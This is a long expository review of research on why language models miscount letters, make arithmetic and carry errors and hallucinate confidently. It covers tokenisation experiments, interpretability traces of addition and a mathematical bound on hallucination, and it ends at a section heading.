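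Numbers seem especially distracting to models. In *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,145 requests that are impossible to carry out but full of numbers that suggest a calculation, such as lighting a cigarette lighter 50 metres under water or preventing yesterday's rain by buying umbrellas today. The best of 12 models, Claude Opus 4.7, objected and declined to go along in 54.8% of cases, and eight models did so in fewer than 30%. The models failed more often on requests with more numbers. These rates do not apply to ordinary use, because Wu and colleagues revised the requests until a strong model failed on them.

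Models often completed a task even after noticing that it was impossible. GLM-5.1, a Chinese model, pointed out the impossibility and went ahead anyway in 44% of cases. Models that had gone along with a request could often state the missing requirement when the researchers asked about it without the task. Like Jo's follow-up question, this suggests that many of the errors come from failing to use knowledge rather than from lacking it.

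### People fail on similar changes

Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, gave 142 people and 46 models the same short questions about everyday events to test whether irrelevant details mislead people. Many writers argue that models only match patterns, since such details mislead them and would not mislead a system that truly reasons. This argument assumes that people, who do reason, are not misled.

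In one question, coffee is on the table, Ali turns on the stove, and the reader must choose whether the coffee gets warmer or colder. People correctly chose "colder" 79% of the time. When stew replaced the coffee, they did so less than 1% of the time, presumably because people imagine stew on a stove. Overall, people were right 71% of the time, and they and the models largely had trouble with the same kinds of question. Gemma 4 12B's results were the most like people's, with a correlation of 0.89 across kinds of question.

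Carelessness does not explain the human errors. In a second group of 70 people, those who got a question wrong tended to get it wrong again when asked it later, and some defended their answers. The questions are open to interpretation, since a reader might suppose that Ali turned on the stove to heat the stew. But that ambiguity is also a problem when judging the models' answers, and it affects several of the tests that critics use against them.

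People also fail after irrelevant changes to a question, so such failures don't prove that a system can't reason. They are better evidence that it does not apply a general method every time. Studdiford and Lupyan think that both people and models mostly match patterns in everyday situations, and do not conclude that models reason abstractly. Their evidence comes from switching off parts of the models' networks. Disabling the parts that responded to details such as "painting" or "mountain" made the models' answers much less like people's, while disabling the parts that responded to relations such as "north of" had less effect. They could not do the same to people, so their conclusion about people rests on the similarity between people's errors and the models' errors.

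The similarity also has limits. DeepSeek-R1 scored 90% and GPT-5.2 scored 87%, well above the human average, and their answers resembled people's less because they avoided many of the common mistakes. The study did not give people the sibling problem, on which GPT-4 went from nearly always right to nearly always wrong when only the numbers changed. People's trouble with the stew problem does not show that their accuracy would change as much when the numbers in the sibling problem changed.

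## Experiments on spelling, letter counting and tokens

The usual explanation for miscounted letters is that models receive tokens rather than letters. *StochasTok* (Sims, Foster and colleagues, 2026), for example, calls tokenisation a key factor in such failures. On this account, a model given the word "strawberry" is a little like a person who hears it spoken and has to count the r's from memory of the spelling.

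If this is right, models should find it hard to learn which letters a token contains, their errors should depend on how the tokeniser splits the word, and the errors should disappear when the model receives the word as single letters. Experiments confirm that models learn the letters in a token slowly. Results are mixed on whether errors depend on how the word is split, and models that received single letters did no better.

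### What a model has to know about each token

To answer questions about the letters in "strawberry", a model that receives the word as three tokens needs to have learned these facts:

| Token | Letters | Number of r's | Where the r's are |
|---|---|---|---|
| st | 2 | 0 | – |
| raw | 3 | 1 | 1st letter |
| berry | 5 | 2 | 3rd and 4th letters |

To count the r's, the model needs only the information in the third column. To find the position of the last r, it has to know the length of every earlier token and the order of the letters inside "berry", which gives 2 + 3 + 4, the ninth letter. If tokens are the obstacle, questions about a letter's position should therefore be harder than questions about how many times it appears.

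The model also has to learn such facts separately for tens of thousands of tokens. GPT-4o's tokeniser treats "strawberry" as one token after a space and three tokens otherwise, and the token numbers for the two versions are unrelated. Other tokenisers split words differently. According to *How Long Is a Piece of String?* (2026), "antidisestablishmentarianism" is four tokens for one model and nine for some early Llama models.

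### How models learn to spell

Ordinary text rarely mentions which letters a word contains, because readers can see them. Models learn some spelling anyway. Sato and Sasano (2026), in *How Do Language Models Acquire Character-Level Information?*, trained a small classifier, called a probe, to tell from a token's embedding whether the token contains a given letter. The probe was right 84% of the time for GPT-J, an older public model, and 67% for a small model that the researchers trained themselves, compared with 50% for guessing. For the small model, the probe was right 80% of the time on tokens of up to three letters and 62% on tokens of seven or more.

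Part of this knowledge comes from the tokeniser. When Sato and Sasano replaced every letter in the small model's training text at random, the probe still scored 58%. With whole words as tokens, the score fell to 50%. A tokeniser joins some pairs of letters before others, so which tokens tend to follow one another depends partly on the letters at their edges. Normal text adds clues because words with similar spellings often have related meanings or grammar.

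Larger models can spell well when they write the letters out. Hiraoka and Inui (2025), in *Spelling-out is not Straightforward*, gave four models of about 7 billion parameters single tokens of at least five letters. Llama 3 8B spelled 94% of them perfectly, while Amber, the weakest, spelled 59%. Little beyond the first letter could be read from the embeddings alone, and the later letters became readable only deeper in the network, from about halfway through in Llama 3. A model that writes a word out can recover one letter per step, but a model that has to give a count immediately must recover all the letters and add them up in a single pass.

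In *The Strawberry Problem*, Cosma, Rușeti and colleagues (2025) tracked how models learn to work with the letters inside tokens. They built an artificial language in which each word was a random string of letters and a single token, and trained small models on 19 tasks. Seven tasks dealt with whole words, such as reversing their order, and 12 required knowledge of letters, such as removing every "r" from a sentence. The models learned the letter tasks late and quite suddenly. With a vocabulary of 8,192 four-letter words, a model of 10 million parameters had not reached 0.5% accuracy on the letter tasks after 750,000 training steps, while one of 150 million parameters reached it in 81,000.

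Cosma and colleagues explain the sudden change with percolation, a theory of how networks become connected. The model learns links between tokens and letters one at a time, and the ability spreads once enough of the links join up. The theory predicts that the delay grows with the square root of the vocabulary size, so doubling the vocabulary should multiply the delay by about 1.4. In the two larger models, the delay rose from 180,000 steps to 260,000 and from 81,000 to 110,000, close to the prediction.

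None of the 19 tasks involves counting, though, and the models were tiny. The experiment is good evidence that tokens make models learn to spell later, but it does not explain why a much larger model that can spell "berry" would miscount the r's in it.

### Do errors depend on how the tokeniser cuts a word?

In *CharBench*, Uzan and Pinter (2026) looked for a link between errors and tokens in 175,000 strings of four to ten characters. They asked seven models from 2023 and 2024 four kinds of question, with random sampling turned off.

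| Question | Example | Average accuracy | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often does a letter appear? | s in "mississippi": 4 | 77% | 89% |
| How many different letters are there? | "balloon": 5 | 48% | 66% |
| Where does a letter first appear? | e in "cheese": 2 | 44% | 65% |
| Where does a letter last appear? | n in "cinnamon": 7 | 32% | 63% |

Counting how often a letter occurs in a word, as in the question about the r's in "strawberry", is the easiest type of question in the test. Questions about letter positions are much harder, as the token explanation predicts, but the test numbers positions from zero, which may cause some of the errors.

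Uzan and Pinter then calculated how strongly correct answers went with various properties of the word. A correlation runs from −1 to 1, where 0 means no linear relation and a negative number means that accuracy falls as the property increases. These are averages over the seven models:

| Question | Word length | Size of the right answer | Number of tokens | Length of the token holding the letter |
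|---|---|---|---|---|
| How often a letter appears | −0.21 | −0.31 | −0.05 | – |
| How many different letters | −0.38 | −0.23 | −0.14 | – |
| First position | −0.19 | −0.31 | 0.00 | −0.23 |
| Last position | −0.19 | 0.07 | −0.04 | −0.15 |

For a model that counts letters with 77% accuracy, a correlation of −0.21 means that accuracy is about 9 percentage points lower on words with two more letters. A comparable increase in the number of tokens is associated with a drop of only 2 points. On questions about position, the length of the token that contains the letter matters more. For GPT-4o, the best of the seven models, this length had the strongest correlation with accuracy on both position tasks (about −0.25).

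Tokenisation could still cause miscounts even though the correlation between the number of tokens in a word and accuracy was near zero. The models received every word in the test as tokens, so if tokens made all words equally hard, accuracy would be low everywhere and the correlation would still be zero. Two effects could also cancel out, because longer words tend to have more tokens, but among words of equal length, more tokens means shorter pieces, whose letters are easier to learn.

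The strongest correlation for counting, −0.31 for the true count, may partly reflect a tendency to guess low. Models tended to undercount on this task, and a model that usually gives small numbers will be right more often when the true count is small. The correlations for token length are also hard to interpret, because long tokens occur in long words and a simple correlation cannot separate the effects of token length and word length.

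*SyntaxBench* (Larni, Nahed and colleagues, 2026) controlled for word length by pairing English words with random strings of equally many letters. Tokenisers cut the random strings into smaller pieces, averaging 1.9 letters compared with 3.2 for the English words. If unfamiliar text were the main problem, the random strings should be harder. Of 197 comparisons across eight open models and six tasks, 25 showed a significant difference, and the random strings were easier in 23 of those. This supports the token explanation, but the other 172 comparisons showed no clear difference.

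Another of their results shows that the difficulty can't come only from tokens hiding their letters. When the models had to give the number of letters in an English word without reasoning first, they were right 98% of the time if the word was a single token and 46% if it was six tokens or more, even though a single token hides its letters most completely. The models may have memorised the lengths of common words and made mistakes when they had to add up the lengths of several tokens. Words of six or more tokens are also much longer, which may explain some of the errors.

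### Giving models the letters

Xu and Ma (2024), in *LLM The Genius Paradox*, asked nine models how often a letter occurs in each of 500 English words. GPT-4o was right 82% of the time, and the eight smaller open models scored between 27% and 61%. The correct answers averaged 1.22 and were never below 1, so at least 78% of them were 1, and a program that always answered "1" would have outscored all eight smaller models.

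Xu and Ma then made the tokeniser split the word into separate letters, and accuracy stayed about the same or fell. Putting dashes, spaces or commas between the letters did not reliably help either. They concluded that tokenisation is not the cause of the errors.

Uzan and Pinter object that such input differs from what the models saw in training and makes the text longer, either of which could hide a benefit. Another of Xu and Ma's experiments partly answers this. When they spelled out whole film reviews letter by letter, the models judged whether the reviews were favourable almost as well as before, so the models could read text in this form. But judging a review's tone takes only a few recognisable words, while counting needs every letter. The counting experiment shows that seeing the letters is not enough for a model trained on tokens, but not how well a model would count if it had worked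 with letters from the start.

Accuracy also varies with the wording of the question, which is further evidence against a purely token-based account of the errors. On the same test words, GPT-4o's accuracy ranged from 82% to 93% across five human-written wordings, and Llama 3's from 25% to 55%. Some wordings may have led the models to write out steps before answering, but even so, accuracy evidently depends partly on what a model does with the tokens.

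Xu and Ma also tested a theoretical claim by Yehudai and colleagues that a model's ability to count depends on the size of its embeddings, so words with more distinct letters should be harder. They found no such effect in GPT-4o or Llama 3. Accuracy fell instead for words longer than ten letters, consistent with the effect of word length in CharBench.

### The right count inside the network

A model can hold the right count internally and still give a wrong answer. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (Datta, Marreddy and colleagues, 2026) examined Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. The models completed sentences such as "The number of 'i's in 'distribution' is" with a single token. The correct answer was 1, 2 or 3 equally often. Most models scored close to the 33% that guessing would give, and several Qwen and Gemma models answered "1" nearly every time.

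At the last token of the word, a probe could read the correct count from the model's activations with more than 80% accuracy in most layers, including for words that were not in its training data. This held whether or not the model went on to answer correctly. At the end of the prompt, where the model produces its answer, the probe was less accurate but could often still read the count.

Datta and colleagues traced the failure to the last layers. In Qwen2.5-3B, parts of the last two layers shifted about 21 percentage points of probability from the right answer towards the wrong one. The researchers describe this as active suppression, which may be too strong. They measured it only on questions the model got wrong, so some layer had to make the wrong answer more likely than the right one, and networks often settle on an output in their late layers. The probe results don't depend on this interpretation,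 although a probe can find information that the model can't use.

Models also make errors when they count repetitions of a whole token. Tokenisation cannot cause these errors, because each item to be counted is itself a token. *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (2026) reports a similar gap between internal state and answer on this task.

### Remedies

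The simplest remedy is to have the model work in steps. In Xu and Ma's tests, GPT-4o's accuracy on all the counting tasks rose to nearly 100% when it reasoned before answering. The tokeniser was the same, so information about the letters must already have been in the model. Reasoning models also do much better on similar tasks. *TASE* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on ten kinds of task involving words, characters and their parts. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 87% in English, compared with 40% for GPT-4.1. The two models differ in other ways too, so reasoning may not account for the whole gap.

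Larni and colleagues compared models with their own reasoning switched on and off, and found that it helped less consistently. On English words of six or more tokens, models gave the correct length 75% of the time with reasoning and 46% without. But Qwen3.6-27B's accuracy at recognising palindromes fell from 95% to 89% with reasoning on. Reasoning steps can introduce errors, as in the transcripts where models spelled "strawberry" correctly but still doubted or miscounted the r's.

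Even with reasoning, the models did poorly on long texts. When Larni and colleagues asked for the passage between two character positions in a document of several hundred words, the best model was right 6.75% of the time. A person would find this tedious and probably make mistakes, but a program can do it in one line.

Code is therefore the more dependable remedy, if the model uses it and writes it correctly. Xu and Ma found that models specialised in programming solved the counting tasks when asked for a Python program but failed when asked the question directly, so developers have to prompt or train a model to use code. Small models also made mistakes in the code itself when tested on a wider range of text operations. *StringLLM* (2024) reports that three of them solved only 14% to 22% of tasks on random strings by writing programs, and that further training raised this to between 67% and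 74%.

Training a language model to count a given letter can make it worse at related tasks. Xu and Ma report that after training on 10,000 worked examples, Llama 3's accuracy at counting a given letter rose from 35% to 70%. Its accuracy at counting the distinct letters in a word fell from 58% to 35%, and its accuracy at giving a word's length fell from 75% to 64%.

Another approach is to change what the network receives. Cosma and colleagues added a small module that gives the model information about the letters in each token. It added about 9% to the size of their smallest model, which then began to learn the letter tasks after 77,000 steps instead of more than 750,000. Without the module, a model needed roughly 15 times as many parameters to learn as early. The module also helped with sentences from Wikipedia and the real tokenisers of GPT-2 and Llama 2, but nobody has shown that it helps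 a model the size of a leading chatbot.

Byte-level models read text as bytes, the units in which computers store characters, instead of tokens that can span several letters. Each English letter is one byte. Larni and colleagues note that early byte-level models, such as ByT5, were more robust on character tasks but never became the standard. Such models require more computation, and Cosma and colleagues point out that they also learn more slowly and need more data. Work on them continues, for example in *Bolmo* (2025). Better letter counting alone is a weak reason to accept these drawbacks if a developer's model can already spell or call a program.

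### How much of the failure tokenisation explains

Tokenisation explains why questions about letters are hard for language models. The models receive tokens instead of letters, so they have to learn from indirect clues which letters a token such as "berry" contains. Tokenisation also accounts well for why finding a letter's position is harder than counting letters, and why long tokens make this harder still.

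Missing letter information probably explains a smaller share of the wrong answers to simple counting questions. In Datta and colleagues' tests of small models that answer in one step, about 60% to 67% of answers were wrong, but probes failed to read the correct count at the end of the word in fewer than 20% of cases. These figures suggest that in at least two-thirds of the errors, the information was present and the model failed to use it. The estimate is rough because the two tests used different words, and it may be too high because the probes may have done some of the counting themselves.

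The two causes are hard to separate, because tokenisation may also be why models are bad at using what they know about letters. Tokenised text gives them little practice at it. Settling this would require training two large models that differ only in whether they read tokens or letters, and making both answer without intermediate steps. Until then, the best-supported view is that tokens make spelling hard to learn, and that answering without intermediate steps turns partial knowledge into wrong answers. Neither problem has much bearing on whether a model can complete a long proof or write a working program, since those tasks leave room for intermediate steps and rarely require counting letters.

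## Studies of how models do arithmetic

Language models also receive numbers as tokens. Arithmetic is easier to study than spelling or recall because researchers know the exact procedure for a sum and can compare it with what the network computes. They have found that models answering without written steps generally combine approximate methods instead of following the schoolbook one. These methods usually work on small numbers but fail more often as the numbers get longer.

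### Adding 36 and 59

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic traced this sum through Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from October 2024, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). They built a more readable approximation of the network out of units called features. A feature tends to respond to one recognisable pattern, such as a number that ends in 9. They then followed which features strengthened which others to produce the answer.

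The study found that the model added 36 and 59 along two parallel paths. One path estimated the size of the answer. A feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60 strengthened a feature for sums near 92. The other path found the exact last digit. A feature for adding a number that ends in 6 to a number that ends in 9 strengthened a feature for sums that end in 5. The number closest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, the right answer.

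The estimate can be rough, because any value between 90 and 100 is closer to 95 than to 85 or 105. But if the estimate were 89, the two paths together would give 85, which is ten too low.

When the researchers asked the model how it got 95, it replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens, but the trace showed the same two paths as before. The model learned to explain sums from people's written explanations, which need not match how it calculates. Its account of a sum done without written steps is therefore poor evidence of how it got the answer.

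The model also uses the feature for 6 + 9 outside plain sums. Given a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, it predicted the year 1995, which is 1959 + 36. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for 9 + 9, the prediction changed to 1998. This is stronger evidence than the trace alone, because the intervention changed the real model's answer in the way the explanation implied. Still, the method gave a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts the researchers tried, and the published examples come from that quarter.

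### Numbers as positions on clocks

In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) looked at how three other models represent numbers. They tested the models on every sum of two numbers from 0 to 99. Llama 3.1 8B got 98.0% right, GPT-J 80.5% and Pythia-6.9B 77.2%.

In each model, part of a number's representation grew steadily with the number's size, and other parts rose and fell in waves that repeated every 2, 5, 10 or 100 numbers. Such a wave works like a clock hand that makes one full turn every T numbers. For a number a, the hand points to the position cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T). To add two numbers, the model can add the turns of their hands and ignore whole turns:

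| Numbers per full turn | 36 | 59 | Sum | What the sum's hand shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | The answer is odd |
| 5 | 1/5 | 4/5 | 0 | It is a multiple of 5 |
| 10 | 6/10 | 9/10 | 5/10 | It ends in 5 |
| 100 | 36/100 | 59/100 | 95/100 | Its last two digits are 95 |

The faster hands protect the answer against small errors, because neighbouring numbers are 36 degrees apart on the hand that turns every ten numbers but only 3.6 degrees apart on the slowest hand. The slowest hand would be enough on its own if the network could read it perfectly. When Kantamneni and Tegmark tried adding with only a straight-line representation taken from GPT-J, they got fewer than 20% of sums up to 100 right, while GPT-J itself got more than 80%.

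The researchers also replaced GPT-J's activations with values computed from this formula, and these values kept most of the information the model needed for addition. But they could not find the exact operation that combines the representations of the two numbers into one for their sum, and the formula fitted Llama less well.

GPT-J's wrong numerical answers were 10 too low in 46% of cases and 10 too high in 28%. A better explanation than forgotten carries is that GPT-J gives high probabilities to several numbers with the right last digit and sometimes picks the wrong one. Forgotten carries would produce low answers mostly when the last digits add up to ten or more, but the low answers did not follow that pattern. In Sato's tests, the wrong products from the Qwen2.5 models were also mostly off by a multiple of ten.

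An earlier study, *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024), described much the same process as a "bag of heuristics", or collection of rules of thumb. It examined individual neurons, the network's smallest computing units, in four models, including GPT-J and Llama 3 8B. When Llama 3 8B was given 226 − 68, one neuron responded because the result lay between 150 and 180, and it raised the probability of the numbers in that range. Other neurons responded to different patterns, such as an even first number. Each neuron added a little support to many answers, and the model chose 158 because it had the most support in total.

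To test this account, the researchers switched off all the neurons that followed a given rule. Accuracy fell by an average of 29 percentage points on problems to which the rule applied. Rules also applied to the problems that Llama got wrong, but in total they gave the right answer slightly less support.

The two studies reach different conclusions about whether models use an algorithm, but their findings are compatible. Neurons that respond to a number's size and its position in several repeating cycles would look like they follow rules about ranges and remainders. On either account, the right answer has to score higher than the alternatives, and when the gap is small, the model can get one sum right and a very similar one wrong.

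### Why carries fail in long sums

Those studies used numbers short enough for the answer to fit in one token. A longer answer takes several tokens, and a model writes them from left to right, while carries move from right to left. To write the first digit of 147 + 255, it must already have computed whether the later columns will produce a carry.

*The Lookahead Limitation* (Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann, 2025) found that Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B, which write one digit per token, seem to account for only the next column to the right when they write each digit of a sum. Both models did well on sums like 147 + 293, where the tens add up to 13 and so must carry into the hundreds. They often got the first digit wrong on sums like 147 + 255, where the tens add up to 9 and carry only if the units do.

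This shortcut works most of the time because only 10 of the 100 possible pairs of digits add up to 9, the sum that leaves the carry uncertain. A model that guessed in those cases and was right in all the others would get the first digit right 95% of the time. Baeumel and colleagues put the figure at 97.4% because they treated all 19 possible column sums as equally likely. Mistral scored 94.6% and Gemma 97.1%. The shortcut is less reliable with more numbers to add, because the carry can be larger. With four numbers, nine of the 37 possible column sums leave the carry uncertain.

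In *The Shape of Addition*, Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found a more gradual version of this weakness in Qwen3-4B when it added three ten-digit numbers. They propose that the network estimates the carry as a continuous quantity and then rounds it down. The true value of that quantity is the sum of the digits one column to the right divided by 10, plus the sum for the next column divided by 100, and so on. For the hundreds digit of 147 + 255, that gives 9/10 + 12/100, or 1.02, so the carry is 1, but an estimate slightly below 1 would round down to 0.

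If the estimate contains random noise, errors should be common when the true value is near a whole number and rare when it is halfway between two. Wen and colleagues found this pattern, and the best fit put the standard deviation of the noise at about 0.05. Applying that figure to short sums shows how sharply the risk can vary (the noise in a real short sum may be smaller):

| Sum | Value before rounding down | Right carry | Chance of a wrong carry |
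|---|---|---|---|
| 231 + 124 | 0.55 | 0 | Almost none |
| 147 + 293 | 1.40 | 1 | Almost none |
| 256 + 142 | 0.98 | 0 | 34% |
| 147 + 255 | 1.02 | 1 | 34% |

The researchers also used probes to read the column sums and the carry from the network, then used these values to correct the output. This raised the share of correct digits only from 86% to 90%. When they supplied the true carry and read only the column sum from the network, accuracy reached 96%, which suggests that the carry was the main weakness.

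Larger models make similar errors. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) asked models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to add two numbers of equal length, with 100 sums for each length from 1 to 100 digits. Without tools, every model's accuracy fell well below 100% as the numbers got longer, and most models made some errors at 20 digits. In many of the errors, which the researchers call close carries, the model carried a 1 from a column that added up to 9 or failed to carry a 1 from a column that added up to 10. Close carries made up most of Claude Opus 4.1's errors.

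Errors on close carries seemed to be independent of one another, so an error becomes more likely as a sum contains more of them. In random numbers, about 19% of columns add up to 9 or 10, counting any incoming carry. If a model failed on 1% of close carries, a figure chosen for illustration, it would avoid these errors in 99.6% of two-digit sums, 96% of 20-digit sums and 83% of 100-digit sums.

### Grouping digits from the left or the right

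Models get other long sums wrong because they misalign the digits, as if they had written one number a few places too far to the left. For example, shifting 555,555 one place to the left before adding 123,456 gives 5,679,006 instead of 679,011. This was the main kind of error for GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in Bie and colleagues' test.

The way a tokeniser groups digits can make such errors more likely. According to *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026), Qwen models read one digit per token, while OpenAI's recent open models and newer Llama models have tokens for numbers of up to three digits. People group the digits of long numbers from the right, as in 1,000,000, but *Broken Tokens?* (2025) describes how Llama 3.1's tokeniser groups them from the left, splitting this number into 100, 000 and 0.

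Singh and Strouse (2024), in *Tokenization counts*, measured the effect on the March 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, whose tokeniser also groups from the left. They forced it to group from the right by adding commas to the numbers:

| | Grouped from the left | Grouped from the right |
|---|---|---|
| First number | 830 208 0 | 8 302 080 |
| Second number | 352 945 6 | 3 529 456 |
| Answer | 118 315 36 | 11 831 536 |
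| GPT-3.5's accuracy on such sums | 75.6% | 97.8% |
| GPT-4's accuracy on such sums | 84.4% | 98.9% |

With grouping from the right, each token in the answer covers the same place values as the tokens above it. Grouping from the left can break this alignment. Here the first tokens, 830 and 352, add up to 1,182, or 1,183 with the carry from the next group, so the fourth digit has to go into the answer's second token. When the answer was longer than both numbers, as it is here, GPT-3.5 answered only 8% of left-grouped sums correctly. In nearly all the others, it got the first three digits right and the fourth wrong.

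Alignment is the most likely reason the commas helped. Their familiarity probably doesn't explain it, because other symbols, such as #, worked about as well in the same positions. The extra tokens they give the network to compute with probably don't explain it either, because separators placed from the left did not help. GPT-3.5 also did nearly as well when it first rewrote the sum with commas, so it could convert one grouping into the other.

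Bie and colleagues found traces of this problem in the newer GPT-5. It was more accurate on numbers whose length was a multiple of three, where both ways of grouping the digits give the same tokens. Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-4o most often misplaced a number by three digits, while the Gemini models usually misplaced it by one.

Some developers have changed their tokenisers. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes a model whose tokeniser splits 1234567 into 1, 234 and 567, and cites Singh and Strouse for this choice. In *The Effect of Scripts and Formats on LLM Numeracy* (2026), some models did as well or better when numbers had correctly placed commas, but Gemini 2.5 Pro did consistently worse on formatted numbers.

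### Why long multiplication is hard to learn

Each digit of the answer usually depends on more pairs of digits in multiplication than in addition. When a model multiplies two four-digit numbers, the last digit of the answer depends on one pair, while the thousands digit depends on ten, four in its own column and six that can send carries into it.

Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, trained small networks on such products, and the networks got fewer than 1% right. They learned the digits at both ends of the answer but never the middle ones. A network with 12 layers instead of two did no better.

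Another training method worked on the same small design. The researchers first showed the network the intermediate steps, then removed them a few at a time until only the question and answer remained. The network then got every product right without writing any steps. It had learned to store the products of pairs of digits at earlier positions in the text and retrieve them later. So the small network could do the task, but ordinary training did not teach it how. Size may help too, since Bai and colleagues cite an experiment in which a model with 2 billion parameters reached 95%.

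Satariyan, Cousin and Biau (2026), in *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable*, raised a small network's accuracy on four-digit multiplication from 1% to 89% by training it with spaces between the digits. They think each space helps by giving the network a position where it can work out the next digit without also having to represent the previous one. The exact size of the gain is uncertain, because they trained only one network without spaces, and two other networks trained with spaces reached 78% and 80%.

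The network represented the carry as an angle on a ring at the position before each digit. When the researchers copied that state from one problem to another, they could make the network answer as if the carry were different. Most of the remaining errors were in the middle of the answer and were off by one. GPT-5.2's wrong answer to 127 × 82, which Sato found, was also one too low in a single digit, but the cause may have been different.

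Wei (2026), in *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication*, argues that multiplication seems hard only because models read numbers as a line of text. Wei arranged binary numbers on a grid, where each step involves only neighbouring cells. A network with 321 parameters, trained on numbers of two to six binary digits, then got every tested product right for numbers of up to 4,096 binary digits (more than 1,200 decimal digits). But the grid already contained the product of every pair of digits, so the network only had to learn to line them up, add them and carry. The result is good evidence that layout matters, but it does not show that a chatbot could learn to multiply as easily.

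### Is 9.11 larger than 9.9?

In July 2024, users noticed that GPT-4o and several other leading chatbots said 9.11 was larger than 9.9. The larger number is 9.9, since it equals 9.90. The models probably compared the digits after the point as whole numbers, and 11 is larger than 9. Tokenisation may contribute to the error, since many tokenisers turn "11" into a single token.

Version 9.11 of a program is newer than version 9.9, 11 September (9/11) is later than 9 September (9/9), and Bible verse 9:11 follows verse 9:9. All of these are common in web text, so a model could learn this order from them and wrongly apply it to decimals.

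Transluce, an AI research lab, tested this idea in October 2024 on Llama 3.1 8B, which made the same mistake with 9.8 and 9.11. The lab's software found groups of active neurons associated with the September 11 attacks and with Bible verses. When the researchers switched off such neurons, the model answered correctly.

The intervention is good evidence that these neurons contributed to the error in that model. It is weaker evidence that the model confused decimals with dates or verses, because software generated the labels and a neuron may respond to more than its label describes. The intervention also does not show why GPT-4o, a different and much larger model, gave the same answer.

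As with the strawberry question, newer models may have learned the answer. A better test would use new pairs, such as 6.8 and 6.13, and ask which number is higher, both as prices and as software versions. The right answer differs between the two cases, so a model can't pass by always choosing the same number.

### Everyday calculations and calculators

People ask chatbots for a loan payment or a drug dose more often than for a 20-digit sum. In late 2025, Omni Calculator, which runs online calculators, published ORCA, a benchmark of 500 practical problems in subjects such as finance, health and physics. The five chatbots it tested got between 45% and 63% right. Of their errors, 35% were in rounding and 33% in calculation. The company has an interest in showing that chatbots calculate badly, and the models it tested are now about a year old.

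A calculator would fix only some of these errors. If each type of error made up the same share of every chatbot's mistakes, removing all the calculation mistakes would raise the best score from 63% to about 75%. Removing the rounding errors as well would raise it to about 88%. The remaining errors, such as choosing the wrong formula or misreading the question, would need a different remedy.

Writing out the steps can prevent many calculation mistakes. Satariyan and colleagues' network got every four-digit product right when it wrote out its working.

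In Bie and colleagues' test, Gemini 2.5 Pro was far more accurate on long sums with code than without it, because it usually wrote a short program to add the numbers. Its remaining errors occurred when it did not use the tool or copied the result wrongly. In a hypothetical example, if a model used the tool for 95% of long sums, copied 99% of those results correctly, and got 40% of the other sums right, it would answer about 96% correctly overall. About three-quarters of its errors would come from sums for which it did not use the tool, so a more accurate calculator would not prevent them.

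## Mathematical explanations of confident errors

Approximate arithmetic can explain a wrong digit in a long sum, but not why a model that has never seen someone's birthday gives a date instead of saying "I don't know". Three researchers at OpenAI and one at Georgia Tech offered a mathematical explanation in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, September 2025). They argue that pretraining leads to false statements even if the training text contains none, and that guessing then survives post-training because most tests reward it. They published a revised version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, in *Nature* in April 2026.

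"Why Language Models Hallucinate" includes an example about the birthday of Adam Kalai, one of the paper's authors. The researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for the date three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but Kalai's birthday is in autumn.

### From writing statements to judging them

The first half of the argument compares writing true statements with the simpler task of judging whether a statement is true. Writing is in one sense at least as hard as judging, because a model that writes only true statements must in effect separate them from false ones.

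The researchers start with a finite set of plausible texts, which leaves out gibberish. They divide it into valid texts V and errors E, and write |V| and |E| for the number of texts in each. "I don't know" counts as valid. They assume that the training text contains no errors. The model gives each text a probability, and its error rate is the total probability it gives to the texts in E.

In the judging task, half the examples are valid texts, which appear as often as they do in the training text. The other half are errors picked at random, all equally likely. Any language model can act as the judge: it labels a text valid if the model gives that text a probability above 1/|E|, and labels it an error otherwise. The misclassification rate is the share of examples that it labels wrongly. For any model,

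error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ

The last symbol, δ, measures one kind of miscalibration. It is the gap between the total probability the model gives to the texts the judge accepts and those texts' share of the training text.

The proof looks separately at the judge's two kinds of mistake:

- **Accepting a false text.** The model gives this text a probability above 1/|E|, so the text adds more than 1/|E| to the error rate. It makes up only 1/(2|E|) of the judging task, so it adds at least twice as much to the error rate as to the misclassification rate.
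- **Rejecting a valid text.** Suppose the rejected valid texts make up a share r of the training text, which adds r/2 to the misclassification rate. The model must give all the rejected texts, true and false, a total probability of at least r − δ. The valid ones can account for at most |V|/|E| of this, because there are at most |V| of them and each has a probability of 1/|E| or less. The remainder, at least r − |V|/|E| − δ, goes to false texts.

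Adding the two parts gives the bound, which is almost exact for a single unknown birthday. Suppose the only plausible texts are the 365 possible dates for one person, and a model that was not trained on the right one gives each a probability of 1/365. That is just below the threshold of 1/364, so the judge correctly rejects all the false dates but also rejects the true one, which makes its misclassification rate 50%. It accepts nothing, so δ is zero. The bound is then 2 × 0.5 − 1/364, or 99.7%, and the model's actual error rate is 364/365, also 99.7%.

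The bound is useful only if δ is small, and pretraining tends to make it small. If the model gave the accepted texts too much or too little total probability, scaling all their probabilities by the same factor would improve its predictions. Pretraining adjusts the model to improve its predictions, so it should remove most of this gap.

### Why facts seen once predict errors

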